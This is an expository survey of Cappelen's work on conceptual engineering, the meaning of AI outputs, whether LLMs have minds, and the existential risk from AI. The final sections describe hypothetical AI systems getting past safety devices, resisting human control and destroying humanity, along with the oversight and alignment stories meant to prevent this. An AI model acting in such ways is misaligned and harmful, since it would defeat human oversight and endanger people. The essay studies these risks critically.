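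Koch thinks Cappelen's view makes meaning change too much like an earthquake, which we can study and prepare for but can't sensibly try to bring about. In his review he argues that externalists don't have to accept this view. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland and now refers to the island, because enough people used it that way. Koch thinks a group could do the same on purpose, so he credits groups with "collective long-range control". But "Madagascar" changed its reference through a misunderstanding, so the example shows that usage can change what a name refers to without showing that anyone can control the change. "Planet" would be a better example for Koch, since astronomers voted in 2006 for a new definition that excluded Pluto. Such control is probably easier where people defer to a small group of experts, as they do about planets, than with a word like "family".

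Other critics doubt that the engineer needs to change meanings at all. Koch and colleagues report an example from Jennifer Nado, in which a God of Semantics reveals that "marriage" refers only to unions of a man and a woman and always will, however people use it. Nado thinks campaigners would keep trying to get others to classify same-sex couples as married, and they would surely be right to. This makes Cappelen's thesis somewhat less important, but the campaigners' job would still be hard, because changing how millions of people classify couples is also beyond any one person's control. Mark Pinder gives a more modest example, in which a football pundit announces that she will call nerdy fans who know all the numbers "statisticians", and then argues that former players make better referees than statisticians. If her listeners follow her, she has succeeded, whatever the word means in English.

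### Has the engineer changed the subject?

Even someone who succeeds in changing a concept faces an objection that Peter Strawson first made against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Suppose people have long argued about whether all wars are wrong, and we then change what "war" applies to. Anyone who answers the question after that seems to be answering a different one. As Cappelen puts the worry, "We have the illusion of an answer, but it's a purely verbal illusion" (quoted in McPherson and Plunkett 2024).

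His reply depends on reports of what people say. If two people say "Jill is smart" with slightly different standards in mind, Cappelen points out, we can still truly report that both said that Jill is smart. Similarly, a speaker two hundred years ago and a speaker today can both have said that families are important, even if the word "family" now applies to different households. Since they said the same thing, he concludes, they were talking about the same topic.

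Cappelen had used such reports with Lepore in 2005, but for nearly the opposite purpose. They took the fact that we can report two speakers word for word as a reason to think that a word's content hadn't changed. Now he assumes that the content has changed and uses the reports to show that the speakers said the same thing anyway. In his review, Koch raises a doubt that resembles Hawthorne's criticism of the earlier book. "Salad" once meant a cold dish of mostly green leaves and now also covers warm dishes without leaves. We readily report what people said about salad centuries ago, but perhaps only because we are too lazy to put the word in quotation marks.

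An engineer also can't learn from reports how far she can change a concept and still keep the same topic. Cappelen says there are no fixed rules about this and that "we make up the rules along the way". Tim Sundell asked what makes the topic the same and suggested that it might be the concept's function. Cappelen answers that we may want to change the function too. He thinks a topic lasts as a society or tradition does, through the historical connections between its stages, without a feature common to them all. What counts as the same topic can also depend on who is asking.

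Sawyer (2020), in *The Role of Concepts in Fixing Language*, argues that we can't explain this continuity without concepts. Suppose, for example, that "Latino" once stood for a biological race, and so applied to nobody because there are no such races, and that reformers then redefined it as a social category. The old and new extensions have no members in common, yet the topic seems to be the same. Cappelen agrees, and suggests that the topic is the same because people went on thinking of roughly the same individuals as Latinos. Redefining the word to apply only to blue-eyed Finns would change the topic. This explains the example well, but it relies on what people have in mind when they use the word, which is close to what many psychologists would call a concept. Huetter Almerigi (2024), in *Do you value topic continuity*, asks why we should want continuity at all, since Richard Rorty thought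 philosophers did better to break with old conversations.

### Giving up "democracy"

In *The Concept of Democracy* (2023), Cappelen recommends a break of that kind. He argues that "democracy" and "democratic" mean nothing and that we can easily do better, so we should stop using them. In his view, other terms would let us ask better questions and have more rational political discussions. Abandoning a word also avoids part of the problem of control, since you can stop using it without changing what it means for everyone else. In *Keep using "democracy" in political theory* (2025), Mark Pinder opposes the proposal for that field. Cappelen himself gave grounds for an objection in his 2018 paper, where he argued against always coining new words for new meanings. His reason was that people who will never meet can take part in one long conversation, and often only a shared word connects what they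 say. One of his examples was "democracy". If we drop the word, we may find it harder to see which of our new questions continue the old ones about who should rule and how.

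## How did he come to write about AI, and what has he argued?

Cappelen and Josh Dever published *Making AI Intelligible* in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The project goes back at least to February 2020, a few months before the release of GPT-3, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, count as the first widely recognised LLM. So excitement about chatbots can't have drawn him to the subject, and he doesn't seem to have published an account of what did. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) give as a reason for studying LLMs, which they call "philosophical aliens", that nobody agrees on how to find out whether such systems have minds, but they wrote that several years into the work.

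### What is a credit rating about?

The 2021 book is mostly about simpler systems than chatbots. Its main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that a bank uses to assess loan applicants. The program processes an applicant's records and outputs "high risk". The bank takes this to mean that the applicant probably won't repay, but it isn't obvious why it should mean that. Nobody wrote a definition of risk into the program. It is a neural network, which adjusts many numerical weights as it processes the records of past borrowers, and its builders can't read the meaning of "high risk" off the weights. For all they know, the program is mostly sensitive to how often people have moved house.

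Cappelen and Dever are externalists, so they look outside the program for what its verdict means. Long before such programs existed, bankers used "high risk" for people who might not repay. The builders took the label from them, and the bank acts on the verdict as a judgment about repayment. On this view, that history makes the output a claim about repayment, much as Mia's question in the office was about her colleagues' Okafor. If meaning depended only on what is inside the program, the verdict might be about changes of address, or about nothing. The history also makes it possible for the program to be wrong. If it rejects a reliable borrower who moves a lot, its output is a false claim about her finances, not a true one about her addresses.

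Kripke's theory needs some changes before it fits a machine. He held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others did. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. A credit program presumably intends nothing. Cappelen and Dever think that conditions like Kripke's describe how human beings connect words to things, and that we should look for a more general relation that includes the human one as a special case. They call this de-anthropocentrizing externalism.

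Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need a speaker's intention to have meaning. (They wrote the paper for a volume that Cappelen edited with Rachel Sterken.) In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she is talking about that. Yet what she said seems false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point holds for all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else. They accept that reference depends on the outside world, but not that the outside world alone can determine it.

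They then argue that LLMs lack the necessary intentions. Their requirement is modest, since they allow that an intention can be implicit and consist in a thought leading someone to speak. But an LLM operates on numerical codes for fragments of text, and the same kind of network could process proteins or the brain activity of a fish. They say it learns to predict the next fragment and encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about mammals or baseball.

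That last claim is true only of the first step. As Millière and Buckner explain, the network then revises the numbers for each word, layer by layer, based on the words around it. This removes one reason for thinking that an LLM couldn't intend anything, though it doesn't show that it does. In SmartCredit's case, an externalist can also appeal to the intentions of the builders and the bank, which leave little doubt about what kind of risk is meant. That appeal is harder to make for chatbots, because nobody at OpenAI had any intention about the particular sentence that ChatGPT gives you.

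### The whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots have intentions of their own. They start with what anyone can observe. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and you point out that it was Gareth Evans, it admits the mistake and thanks you. They think almost everyone else in the philosophy of AI is wrong to start with a favourite theory of mind or with facts about the computation.

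The rest of the argument uses principles that link one mental feature to another. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals. The conclusion is the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans. They defend the whole list at once because its parts support one another. For example, it is easier to argue that something has beliefs if it also acts.

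Cappelen and Dever argue against accepting that an LLM answers questions while denying that it knows the answers. They imagine a man called Adam who agrees that Claude, Anthropic's model, has told him the capital of Spain, but denies that it knows what the capital is. They reply that exams would be pointless if correct answers weren't a sign of knowledge. They add that Adam can't explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right, or say whether he should ask it another.

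They answer John Searle's Chinese room by insisting that these links are evidence, not definitions. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces perfect Chinese answers by following a rulebook, which seems to show that good answers don't require understanding. Cappelen and Dever don't deny that possibility. But if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent is no reason to suspect him less. To do better, a sceptic has to identify something the man in the room lacks, then show that minds need it and that LLMs lack it too. The book discusses eight candidates, including a body, the capacity for pleasure and the concept of truth.

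Many sceptics don't get that far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has called LLMs "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player and a van Gogh is pigment in oil, but it doesn't follow that either is just that. A more careful sceptic might say that predicting text explains everything an LLM does. Cappelen and Dever answer that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has granted that LLMs understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what was in dispute. This answer is too quick, because the sceptic could say that text prediction explains the behaviour that made us think LLMs understand, so we have no further reason to believe they do. The sceptic would still need to show this, but it doesn't beg the question.

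Millière and Buckner also reject the inference from "trained to predict text" to "only predicts text", which they call the redescription fallacy. But they have much less confidence in plain observation. An LLM may do well on a test because its training data contained the answers, and fail when someone slightly rewords the questions. So they want carefully controlled experiments and studies of what happens inside the network.

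Against such doubts, Cappelen and Dever argue that people are extremely good at recognising minds. They would put our reliability at well over 99%, since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a person for a machine. An obvious counterexample is ELIZA, an early chatbot that fooled some of its users with canned replies. Cappelen and Dever point out that a vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA was writing "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. But he then asked to talk in person, so he apparently still thought he was writing to a person. Our good record also comes mainly from cases like people, dogs and refrigerators, where there was never much doubt. LLMs learn from human writing to produce the signs we normally rely on, so we should expect our judgment to be at its worst with them.

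Their argument about LLMs' failures is more convincing. Children invent things and adults misremember, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. If aliens with perfect memories denied that we have minds because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago, they would be wrong. So an LLM's mistakes don't show that it has no beliefs, though this doesn't answer Millière and Buckner's worry about its successes.

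Cappelen and Dever take no position on whether LLMs are conscious. They think the question is too hard to treat in passing, and they doubt that "consciousness" picks out a single thing. They also think we can study belief and planning in LLMs without addressing consciousness, as we do in animals. After explaining this, they use the word only in quotations. Leaving the question aside makes their thesis easier to defend.

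### Four ways to survive

Cappelen says that AI systems literally have goals, and he next considered what happens if those goals conflict with ours. In 2025 he published *AI Survival Stories* with Goldstein and Hawthorne in *Philosophy of AI*, a journal hosted by the University of Cologne. The paper begins with a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The argument covers the next few thousand years. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. An AI government that left people free in their private lives wouldn't count.

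Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of the two premises. Critics usually complain that predictions of doom are speculative, and the paper in turn challenges optimists to explain exactly how they think we will survive. It describes four survival stories.

In the first, the technical plateau, building such powerful systems turns out to be too difficult. The main challenge is that AI systems could speed up progress by helping to design better AI systems. Even without superintelligence, millions of systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. Scaling laws also suggest that AI systems become predictably more accurate as developers spend more on computing power. An early plateau looks less likely now that, as Millière and Buckner report, the leading LLMs match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science,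 advanced mathematics and programming. But some of those scores may reflect familiar test material, and defenders of the plateau argue that planning can't come from scaling alone and that human data for training may run short. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

The second story is a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research. The ban would have to hold everywhere for thousands of years, although each developer would gain a great deal by breaking it and everyone would share the risk. Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident could bring about such a ban, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the use of airships. But suppose that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans the research, and in 2040 a stronger system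 gets past the device and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents can do harm by making a ban less likely, and that people who work on safety should also prepare to use accidents to argue for one.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects that a regulator who kept the rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using its victims as a mere means. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally relevant sense. But their paper comes close to what worries Vredenburgh. They write there that people who take this strategy seriously may have reason to favor making companies pay for accidents afterwards over licensing AI systems in advance, while noting that this would prevent fewer accidents.

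In the third story, alignment, powerful AI systems exist but have no goal that requires destroying us. Indifference to us would be enough. A system interested only in obscure mathematics, for example, might leave us alone. But even this system would need energy and chips, and might resist our attempts to control it. If it left for outer space, AI companies would build another that was more useful to them.

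In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that conflict need not lead to destruction. States have conflicting goals and seek power, but they don't usually try to wipe each other out. A father needs some power to look after his children, but that gives him no reason to keep seeking more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter one another, whereas we may have no way to deter something far stronger than us. They also point out that they never called alignment extremely unlikely. Svarc has still found a gap in their argument, since competition for resources explains why an AI system might take some things from us but not why it would take everything.

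The last story is oversight, in which we always detect dangerous systems and switch them off. Any safeguard can fail, because someone might miss the danger or the switch might not work, and over thousands of years even small risks add up. If the risk were one in a thousand every year, the chance of surviving three thousand years would be only about 5%. We could use AI to make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect danger to get ahead of safety from time to time, and one such period could be fatal.

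### Multiplying the failures

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. So to estimate P(doom), Cappelen and colleagues take the chance that each story fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four numbers. If each story has a 50% chance of saving us, P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. At 10% each it is 65.6%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. Someone who puts most hope in alignment and gives the four stories, in order, chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% has a P(doom) of 21.6% in another of their examples.

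The published version repeats two slips from the preprint. It puts P(doom) between roughly 24% and 81% for someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, but the lower figure should be about 32%. It also says that the most optimistic person considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their estimates for destruction. Their estimates for survival are about 99.99% and 34%, so the optimist considers it roughly three times more likely.

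They conclude that P(doom) is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will save us can keep P(doom) under 5% only by also thinking there is more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work if neither plateau does. They think the challenges they have raised make such confidence hard to justify. But the 5% threshold is less secure than it sounds, because giving each of the four ways to survive a 53% chance would already bring P(doom) below it, and nothing in the paper is precise enough to justify choosing 50% over 53%.

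Leonard Dung, another of their critics, objected that the list of stories may be incomplete. There could be many superintelligent systems, and the ones on our side might restrain the others. Each missing story is another chance of survival, so the method gives only an upper bound on P(doom). Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add Dung's case as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They argue that if you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, you will rarely be far off, even though there could be others. This seems optimistic, since we know a lot about why people miss parties and have never seen a species survive superintelligence. Even one more story with a 50% chance would cut a P(doom) of 6.25% to about 3%. They could reply that Dung's case belongs partly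 under oversight, which they are willing to define broadly enough to include AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

They add that the four stories are "a piece of conceptual engineering", a useful way to divide up possible futures but not the only correct one. They also accept that "existential risk" could be defined, as Vredenburgh wants, to include a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing, but they doubt that such a future is very likely. They ask why AI systems that had taken so much from us that we could barely live would stop there.
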